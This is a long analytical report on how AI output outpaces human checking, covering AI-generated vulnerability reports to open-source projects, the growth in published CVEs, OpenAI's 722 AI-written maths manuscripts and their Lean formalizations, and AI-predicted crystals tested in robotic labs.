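Maintainers receive reports from many sources besides Anthropic. OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to the project's article in Infosecurity Magazine. That is a nearly eightfold increase in little more than a year, though 70 is a peak, not an average. The project received just over 400 reports over 12 months, 43 of which led to a published vulnerability.

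Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days of work. At four hours each, 70 reports a month would take 280 hours, enough work for almost two full-time engineers. At a full day each, they would take 560 hours, enough for three to four. At that rate, nine reports a month would have taken less than half of one engineer's time.

The reports that caused curl's first crisis were mostly worthless. Stenberg describes one that cited a function that didn't exist, a debugging session that never took place and a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026 the project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, because the money attracted so many of these reports. Large numbers of reports later began arriving again, and these were mostly accurate about the code, though often wrong about security. Stenberg finds that as reports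 improve, they take longer to review, because maintainers can no longer dismiss them at a glance.

Google has also stopped accepting submissions to its open-source bounty, at least temporarily. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the pause began on 1 October 2026 after a surge of invalid reports, and that Google will reassess the program in early 2027. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that several people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws to its security mailing list, which had become almost unmanageable. Closing a bounty reduces the number of reports, but some of the lost reports would have described real flaws. Counting reports will then make the backlog look smaller, even if those flaws remain in the code.

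Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says its open-source results differ largely because companies can fix their own code directly, while volunteers receive reports from strangers and work through a disclosure process. Patching capacity also depends on money. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

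### Why tests are cheap and judgment isn't

A script can test a suspected flaw, such as a false length in an image file, in seconds, and thousands of computers can run such tests at once. The AI system can also discard its own failed attempts before anyone sees them, which helps explain why so many reports now describe real bugs.

To judge a bug's severity, the engineer needs facts that aren't in the code, such as who can supply the malformed file. If a stranger can send it over the internet, the bug may let them take control of the computer, but if only the computer's owner can supply it, the bug is hardly a security problem. The engineer also has to know whether users ever reach that part of the program and whether the documentation already tells other developers not to use it that way. Stenberg notes that the AI systems tend to find problems no user has ever run into.

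According to the OpenSSL article, ruling out a vulnerability can take longer than confirming one. One working attack confirms that a flaw is exploitable, but to rule that out, an engineer has to consider every input an attacker could supply and every route to the faulty code.

Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a vendor of security tools, in which an AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, assuming 30 minutes per finding, which is low by Stenberg's standards.

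Fixing a flaw safely is a separate task. Software that other programs rely on has to keep behaving as they expect, including in cases that its own tests don't cover. Some of the patches that came with the 45 curl reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. By 18 November the curl team still hadn't dealt with 11 of the reported bugs. Anthropic says high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average, while Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once his team has confirmed a flaw. Those two weeks may include only a few hours of work on the fix, with the rest spent waiting for someone to become free. Hendrix and Faler link a string of outages in November to rushed patches.

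AI could take over some of this work. Jamie Thomas, an IBM executive quoted by TechRadar, wants AI tools to filter out duplicate and bogus reports and assess severity. Finding duplicates looks feasible, because a program can compare two reports of the same crash. Assessing severity is harder, as the gap between the Anthropic model's ratings and the maintainers' ratings shows.

### More than 100,000 published flaws

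The number of published flaws has grown even faster than forecasters expected. A disclosed vulnerability usually gets an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). By VulnCheck's count, the number of entries for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The daily average rose from about 130 to more than 300.

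In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave a median forecast of about 59,000 CVEs for the year, with an upper limit close to 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By June it had raised the forecast to about 66,000. The actual total passed that figure months before the year ended, which shows how uncertain growth rates are, even in the field that measures them best.

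VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI, but it could credit Anthropic with only 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Part of the increase also comes from old flaws that GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and VulnCheck itself have been adding to the records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

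The public list also omits many vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That is more than the total published in the first ten months of the year, so many of them must have no entry of their own. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, who verified their own findings.

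Danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of entries. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) estimates that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved as the total has grown. Attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck finds stable. When a share like this is steady, twice as many flaws means twice as many urgent ones, so it does not justify the conclusion, reported by Help Net Security in June, that the burden of urgent patching would stay flat.

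The checkers who process these entries fell behind before this year's surge. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and other information to CVE entries, and companies' software uses this information to decide what to patch first. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the database now analyzes only the highest-risk ones, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The other entries have in effect moved from the backlog to the idle stock, and companies that use them must do the analysis themselves.

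### Code that AI writes

AI systems also write much of the new code, and each change amounts to a claim that the program still works with the change in it. Developers normally review a change before merging it, and revert it if it causes trouble. If reviewers couldn't keep up, they would probably merge a smaller share of changes, or miss more errors and revert a larger share later.

He and colleagues (July 2026) found that merge and revert rates stayed flat while code output doubled. This is the best evidence in software that checking can keep pace with AI. Reviewers may have become faster with the help of AI tools that read code and run tests. But the rates could also have stayed flat because reviewers read less carefully, since code is reverted only after somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

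Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases, the versions made available to users, by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper end, developers are doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Some of the extra work may be waiting for review or testing, which would make it an uncounted backlog. It may also consist of small edits and experiments that nobody intended to release. Telling these apart would require data on how long finished changes wait before release, which neither the merge rate nor the number of releases measures.

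## Does machine-checked proof keep mathematics from falling behind?

Software maintainers fall behind because a crash test can't settle whether a bug matters. Mathematics looks better placed, since Lean can check every step of a proof and anyone can add computers to check more proofs. The field's largest test so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts at once. More than half came without a machine-checked proof of the main result.

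### What Lean certifies

A Lean file contains a theorem's statement, written as code, and a proof that derives it from the axioms of mathematics and theorems already in Lean's library. When someone compiles the file, a core program called the kernel checks each inference. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an extra axiom, so a reader also has to confirm that the file contains neither. If the file passes both checks, the statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers published an account of one such bug in August 2026. Lean's news page lists a partial remedy from June, a program called Comparator that re-checks proofs independently.

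None of this shows that the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because the statement is well formed.

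A formal statement that is false by mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove it. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it even though it is the wrong theorem.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the paper quickly, but some statements rest on definitions that Mathlib, Lean's main human-reviewed library, doesn't have yet. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure what the proof establishes, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

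He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. A proof is much weaker evidence when the theorem says something exists, because a loose definition can make such a theorem easier to prove.

### The 722 manuscripts

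OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts it produced into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If each family answers one problem, that is claimed progress on about 9% of the problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

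The news site Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, gives the total number of results as 722 in Information Age (2026). That means about 300 have a formal proof and about 420 are left for human readers to check.

Buzzard's count of main theorems without a formal proof is higher, at about 470, while about 250 have one. He counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before finishing some of the formalizations.

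Nobody has timed how long the rest would take to read, so any estimate depends on assumptions. OpenAI's previous batch of ten results ran to 249 pages, or about 25 pages each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. If the October papers are about as long and a specialist needs two hours to check a page line by line, one paper takes 50 hours, and 420 to 470 papers take 21,000 to 23,500 hours. That would occupy 210 to 235 mathematicians for a year if each spent 100 hours refereeing. The total would be a quarter as large at half an hour a page and four times as large at a full working day a page.

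People also have to check the formalized results. If comparing one formal statement with its paper takes five hours, comparing 250 to 300 takes 1,250 to 1,500 hours.

Mathematicians worldwide could probably find 21,000 hours, but each paper needs readers from its own specialty. A number theorist with a spare week is of little help with a paper on operator algebras. Lee notes that long technical papers can take years to referee even in normal times.

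### Corrections so far

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. The company revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. On 12 November, Buzzard still counted three withdrawals.

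Three of the 420 unformalized results is less than 1%, but that counts only the errors people have found. None of these counts shows how many papers have been confirmed by outside mathematicians. A paper may have no correction because it survived a careful reading or because nobody read it.

An earlier trial shows how hard it is to judge such proofs just by reading them. In February, an older OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems whose answers their authors already knew. OpenAI considers at least five of the attempts likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It also believed the model's proof of another problem until the official commentary and outside mathematicians convinced it that the proof was wrong. The October model is much stronger, so its error rate is probably lower, but nobody has measured it. If 5% of the unformalized papers contained a serious error,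 at least 21 would be wrong, and readers would have found three. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

Not every unread paper belongs to the backlog. Some address questions so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested the model had posed them itself. If nobody needs the answers, those papers don't need checking. But specialists will certainly want to check the papers that claim advances on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

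### When every result comes with a formal proof

OpenAI's previous batch, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, needed far less reading because the model formalized all ten results in Lean. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's prices, excluding writing the papers and formalizing them. On the assumptions above, specialists need 50 hours to read the ten statements, compared with 500 hours to read the ten proofs.

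In AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes a proof in Lean and tries again if Lean rejects it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

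Lean rejected the attempts behind the 792 failures, so no referee had to spend time on them. Mathematicians had only the 53 successes to consider, and for each they needed to read only the statement to know what the system had proved. If people had to pick out the correct proofs themselves, success rates of 2.5% and 9% would be far too low to be practical.

This method is much harder to use where Lean's library lacks the necessary tools. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, in an 18-page paper. Formalizing it took 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, mainly because the paper cited a deep result that nobody had formalized, so the Lean code had to derive that result from first principles.

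### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that the two contain different arguments. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the paper bounds the effect of pressure in terms of a single quantity, while the Lean bound also depends on a second one and has a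 different proof.

They use a small example to show how a wrong proof can be translated into Lean code that compiles. A user gives ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT returns a correct proof with the right factors, so the code compiles without exposing the error in the original.

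So the Lean code can verify the theorem without verifying the paper's proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch hardly matters for the yes-or-no question, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 in other work, because nothing in the Lean code supports the four-derivative version.

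Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. That result rules out a single procedure that works for every text, but people or AI systems can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did with help from ChatGPT. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has described the problem only as "apparently" solved and still wants the proof analyzed, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

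### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists (is mathematically well defined) and has a "mass gap" (predicts no massless particles). On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page existence proof written by its model. It gave the material only to a committee of five physicists.

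The committee first concentrated on the formal statement, checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones and whether the code matched the prose (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean. They withheld the prose proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

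Douglas and colleagues reported in a later statement, on 25 November, that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. A kernel could not have caught this problem, because every step of the proof was valid. Five senior physicists finished checking this one theorem statement about two weeks after the announcement, so the five hours assumed above would be far too few for a theorem like this.

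In the committee's judgment, the November code establishes that pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter particles, exists. The code does not address the mass gap, and it does not show whether the 1,147 pages are right, for the same reason as with Navier–Stokes.

In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disputes even the claim about existence and rejects the idea that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. The official description excludes proofs that show only that some limit of approximate theories exists, unless they also establish what that limit is like, and he argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. Woit is a harsh critic who calls the whole announcement a publicity stunt, but Lean can't settle his objection because the two sides disagree about which theorem counts as an answer to the question.

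The committee was criticized for its secrecy, and the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI called for immediate release. On 25 November, the committee published everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed. The items included claims about the theory of quarks and a unified theory of the forces. Woit calls the committee's assessments of these claims "highly incomplete", and the claims are still in the backlog.

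### What formalizing a page costs

Formalization used to take so much work that mathematicians rarely attempted it for new results. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) cites an older estimate by the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk of 40 hours for one textbook page. The table compares that estimate with three AI formalizations from 2026.

| Proof | Length in prose | Length in Lean | Time to formalize |
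|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mathematics, older estimate | 1 page | – | 40 hours of a person's work |
| Erdős distance problem | 18 pages | 1.2 million lines | – |
| Navier–Stokes | More than 96 pages | – | 17 hours, including verification |
| Yang–Mills | Up to 1,147 pages | About 1 million lines | At most 37 days |

The Yang–Mills time runs from 9 September, when OpenAI's models finished the prose proof, to 16 October, when the company finished the formalization. Woit quotes these dates from OpenAI in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The page count is an upper limit because the manuscript also covers theories outside that formalization.

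Navier–Stokes took 17 hours for at least 96 pages, or less than 11 minutes a page. People working at the older rate would have needed at least 3,840 hours, so the time fell by a factor of at least 225. Thakker, writing on a vendor's blog, estimates that the cost fell by a factor of about 10,000, but at these rates that would require a paper of more than 4,000 pages. Both estimates are also based on comparing hours of human work with elapsed hours on an unknown number of computers.

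A proof's page count is a poor guide to how much work it takes to formalize. The distance problem took about 67,000 lines of Lean for each page of prose, and Yang–Mills took about 900. The difference depends largely on how much of the background the library already contains, so formalization should take less work as people and AI systems add to it.

Even compiling a formal proof can be a burden. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could confirm that it compiled only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

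### Will formalization clear the queue?

At the Navier–Stokes pace, one such system would take about 80 days to formalize the remaining 420 papers, at 25 pages each. Several running at once could finish in weeks. OpenAI has promised to add formalizations as it obtains them, so an optimist can reasonably expect that people will no longer need to read most of the unread proofs.

So far, formalization has not cleared the backlog. Lee reported 300 formalized main results within days of the release, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code on 12 November. The two may have counted differently, but the backlog had apparently barely shrunk in five weeks, even though a company could clear it in weeks. One likely reason is gaps in the library. Another is that OpenAI bears the cost of formalizing, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

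Others think formalization only moves the checking elsewhere. The Yang–Mills committee wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in London that the AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

The growth of Lean libraries supports this view. Lean Pool, a collection of formalization projects, replaces Mathlib's human review with automatic checks and review by language models. An earlier copy of its page listed 129 projects and 900,000 lines of code, and a later copy lists 406 projects and 14.9 million lines. In Tau Ceti, the library behind Axiom's classification, people decide what to cover and AI systems write the code. More and more definitions will therefore go unread by people, and a theorem built on them is only as trustworthy as they are.

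People also have to understand a proof before they can build on it. Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among the OpenAI results and couldn't follow the paper. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Héctor Pastén of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had. By the definition used here, a formalized result is verified if its statement is right, even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians told reporters that understanding the results may take months or years.

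Formalization helps least with papers whose proofs haven't been formalized. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which 16 researchers drafted and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warned in June 2026 that AI models produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. This puts reviewers under increasing pressure, according to The Indian Express, and the declaration also raises concerns about the effect on students and early-career mathematicians. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, adds that errors will spread as people build new results on wrong ones. This happened on a small scale with the sign error in October, which brought down two papers besides its own. A company like OpenAI can afford to formalize hundreds of results, but a journal can't assume that every author who uses a chatbot has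 formalized theirs.

If all 722 results had correct formal proofs, people would need to read only the statements, which would take about 3,600 hours instead of 36,000 on the assumptions above. If the number of results keeps doubling, this one-time saving only postpones the date when readers fall behind. However, reading statements gets faster over time in a way that reading proofs doesn't. Once specialists have checked the definitions behind the Hodge conjecture, readers can rely on that check for every later theorem that uses them.

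## How many predicted materials ever get made and tested?

Lean can confirm a proof in minutes, but confirming that a predicted crystal exists requires making it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published 381,000 new crystals that their AI system, GNoME, predicted to be stable. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 500. Since then, the databases have grown far faster than laboratories can make the crystals in them, though almost nobody is waiting for most of those crystals.

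### How a computer predicts a material

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds. Suppose a computer proposes a crystal with equal numbers of X and Y atoms. Equal amounts of two known compounds, X₃Y and XY₃, contain the same atoms in the same proportions, so the new crystal's energy has to be compared with that mixture's. If the known compounds have energies of −0.40 and −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom, the mixture averages −0.50 eV. A new crystal at −0.53 eV would be stable, and one at −0.48 eV would tend to break down into the mixture.

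Doing this for every proportion of the elements gives a surface of lowest energies, the *convex hull*. A crystal on the hull has no lower-energy alternative among the compounds calculated so far, and one above it should eventually decompose. Researchers usually calculate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for working out how electrons behave in a material.

GNoME greatly reduces the computation this search takes. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system altered known crystals to produce more than a billion candidates. Neural networks estimated which were stable, DFT calculations tested the most promising ones, and the results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, DFT confirmed more than 80% of the structures the networks picked. This figure measures how well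 a fast calculation agrees with a slower one, so in this report's terms it describes screening and isn't a true-positive rate.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the crystals in earlier databases. But a structure's stability also depends on the other new structures, and only 381,000 remained on the hull once Merchant and colleagues had added them all. GNoME's discoveries also pushed at least 5,000 older predictions off the hull, and later discoveries could do the same to GNoME's.

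Merchant and colleagues counted the predicted crystals that chemists had already made by searching the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalog of known crystals, for structures added while they were working. The 736 matches show that many of the predictions are right. But they don't give a success rate, because the catalog doesn't record failed attempts and nobody had tried to make most of the other crystals.

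### The count in 2026

GNoME's public file now has 554,054 entries, partly because Google DeepMind has begun to include crystals slightly above the convex hull, according to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026). *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared the file with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) and found 17 structures that chemists had recently made.

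Three other databases, the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria, each list about 100,000 predicted stable compounds, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The databases overlap, so adding their totals would count many compounds twice.

Newer systems can generate crystals without starting from a list. MatterGen, a model published in 2025, can also target a property the user specifies. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore generate as many candidates as they like, so the number of predictions means less every year. Novelty is also hard to guarantee. MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆, but chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971.

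### Why a stable crystal may not form

DFT calculations normally give every atom in a crystal its own fixed position. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), a review of GNoME's results, gives the example of a predicted compound of dysprosium, holmium and rhodium. Dysprosium and holmium are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. The calculation gives them separate positions because it assumes a temperature of absolute zero, whereas heat in a furnace favors random arrangements. If the elements mix, the product is usually a variant of a material that chemists already know.

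Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's database of stable structures and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal, though the known crystal was usually more symmetric. Ten is a small sample, but ten matches out of ten would be unlikely (a chance of about 5%) if fewer than three-quarters of the entries were like this. A known structure made with different elements can still be useful, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that the method could find such new compositions.

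Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 41,667 entries, or 11% of the database, that contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium. Refining a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, which makes it too scarce to use in batteries. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, realistic and useful.

The calculated energies are also uncertain. When Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, about 16% of the crystals with two or three elements were no longer stable. Di Gianluca and colleagues found 31 compounds in more than one database, and 14 of them were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

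DFT can also be wrong about compounds that exist. It predicts that LaMnO₃, which chemists have made many times, is highly unstable. A wrong energy for one known compound can make a predicted compound with a similar composition look stable when it isn't.

### What happened when people tried to make them

Di Gianluca and colleagues, most of them physicists at the University of Florida, tried to make 34 compounds that at least one database listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Eight of the 34 formed either the predicted crystal or a different arrangement of the same atoms. Three of those eight were already in the literature, although the databases hadn't flagged them as known. Only three, or 9% of the 34, were entirely new compounds.

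Ten of the other 26 formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal. Eleven separated into a mixture of other compounds, one formed an unrelated disordered alloy, and the team couldn't identify what had formed in the last four.

The team then looked for signs that could have predicted these results. All eight successes had a low estimated risk of disorder, lay below the hull in OQMD and had a structure that remained stable in simulations of its vibrations. Only 11 of the 34 compounds met all three conditions, so trying only those would have avoided 23 attempts without losing a success. But the team derived this rule from the same 34 results, so it will probably do worse on new compounds.

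Other groups have had very different results, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues. Gautier's group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all new, by staying within one well-understood chemical family. Narayan's group made none of the 15 sulfides and selenides it attempted. Prein's group made 7 of 16 compounds from a database, but six had already appeared in the literature.

### The A-Lab and its critics

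The largest test of database predictions used the A-Lab, a robotic lab at Berkeley that mixes and heats powders, measures the product with X-rays and chooses a new recipe if the first one fails. In November 2023 its developers announced that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and many readers took this to mean 41 new materials.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable, because the software sometimes reported a new compound when a mixture of known ones fitted the data better.

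The developers replied with a correction in 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. They now claim success on 36 of 57 targets. Four of the original successes are inconclusive, and the team dropped another compound because it had been in the training data.

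The critics were right about novelty, but the claim that the robots can make most of their targets has held up better. The remaining disagreement is mainly about disorder. The A-Lab's developers count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a different, usually known, material. If the Florida team had counted its ten disordered products, its success rate would have been 53% instead of 24%, not far from the A-Lab's 63%.

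| Campaign | Compounds attempted | Compounds formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| A-Lab, after the correction | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein's group | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Florida team | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Narayan's group | 15 | 0 | 0 |

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the original A-Lab paper, reports in its corrected text that the robots tried 353 recipes, about six for each target, and that only 30% produced their target. The robots failed to make 17 targets, in 11 cases because the reactions were too slow. The team later made two of the 17 by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to a higher temperature, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that a compound can't exist.

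### From furnace to product

A new version of the A-Lab provides the best recent measurements of how long each step takes. Its robots work inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box, so they can handle materials that air would ruin. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the lab's search for lithium compounds for solid-state batteries from 3 November to 26 December 2025.

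Heating takes up most of the time. The robots needed about 19 minutes to dispense the powders for a sample and 20 minutes to mix them, but an average heating cycle lasted 21 hours. Some materials take longer. The Florida team melted its metals in minutes but then kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms settle into place.

Preparing a heated sample for X-ray measurement took the robots another 37 minutes. Interpreting the resulting X-ray pattern is harder to automate. The usual method, Rietveld refinement, adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. According to *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), the standard score for the match can make a bad fit look good or a good fit look bad, so experts still inspect each fit by eye. A human specialist checked every result from the 240 syntheses behind *What Do LLMs Use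 to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026).

Even specialists sometimes can't tell whether they have made the predicted material. Iron and cobalt atoms differ by one electron and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the Florida team couldn't determine whether two of its compounds had their atoms in the predicted order. Other instruments might settle the question, but using them would take more time.

The next step is to test whether the material is useful, which can be quick. In a search for catalysts that convert carbon dioxide, one automated laboratory tested 30 in two hours, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). But most materials fail at this stage. Fei and colleagues counted a sample as successful if it was mostly the intended crystal and conducted lithium ions reasonably well. Of the samples that the AI agents proposed, one of the first 75 and four of the last 75 met this standard.

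A laboratory discovery typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). Laboratory robots can do little to shorten most of that time, because companies also have to learn how to manufacture the material cheaply and build it into a product.

### How long would robots need for the whole list?

The A-Lab tried 57 compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one laboratory would need 311 years to try GNoME's 381,000 crystals. The nitrogen-filled version made 352 samples in 53 days, or 6.6 a day, and would need 157 years to make one sample of each crystal. If each crystal needed six recipes, as in the A-Lab, it would need about 940 years.

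Better scheduling would help a little. The nitrogen-filled laboratory has two furnaces that hold six samples each, so with 21-hour cycles it could heat almost 14 samples a day, about twice as many as it did. Some self-driving laboratories are much faster. One makes an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, per workday, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*. At that rate, it would get through 381,000 in about seven years. However, it varies the recipe for a type of device that people already know how to make, and can't test whether an arbitrary predicted crystal exists.

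A government could build a hundred A-Labs and finish in about three years, but X-ray specialists would then probably become the bottleneck. If checking each pattern took an hour, one specialist would need 353 hours, or almost nine working weeks, to check the A-Lab's 353 samples. The robots produced them in less than two and a half weeks, so the load ratio would be about 3.6. Checking only the best sample for each target would take 57 hours, and the specialist could keep up.

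AI may reduce this work. The Florida team used a program to search for matching compounds and had Anthropic's Claude models run refinements, but the researchers directed each task and chose the final structures. They don't report how many hours this saved.

### Backlog or idle stock?

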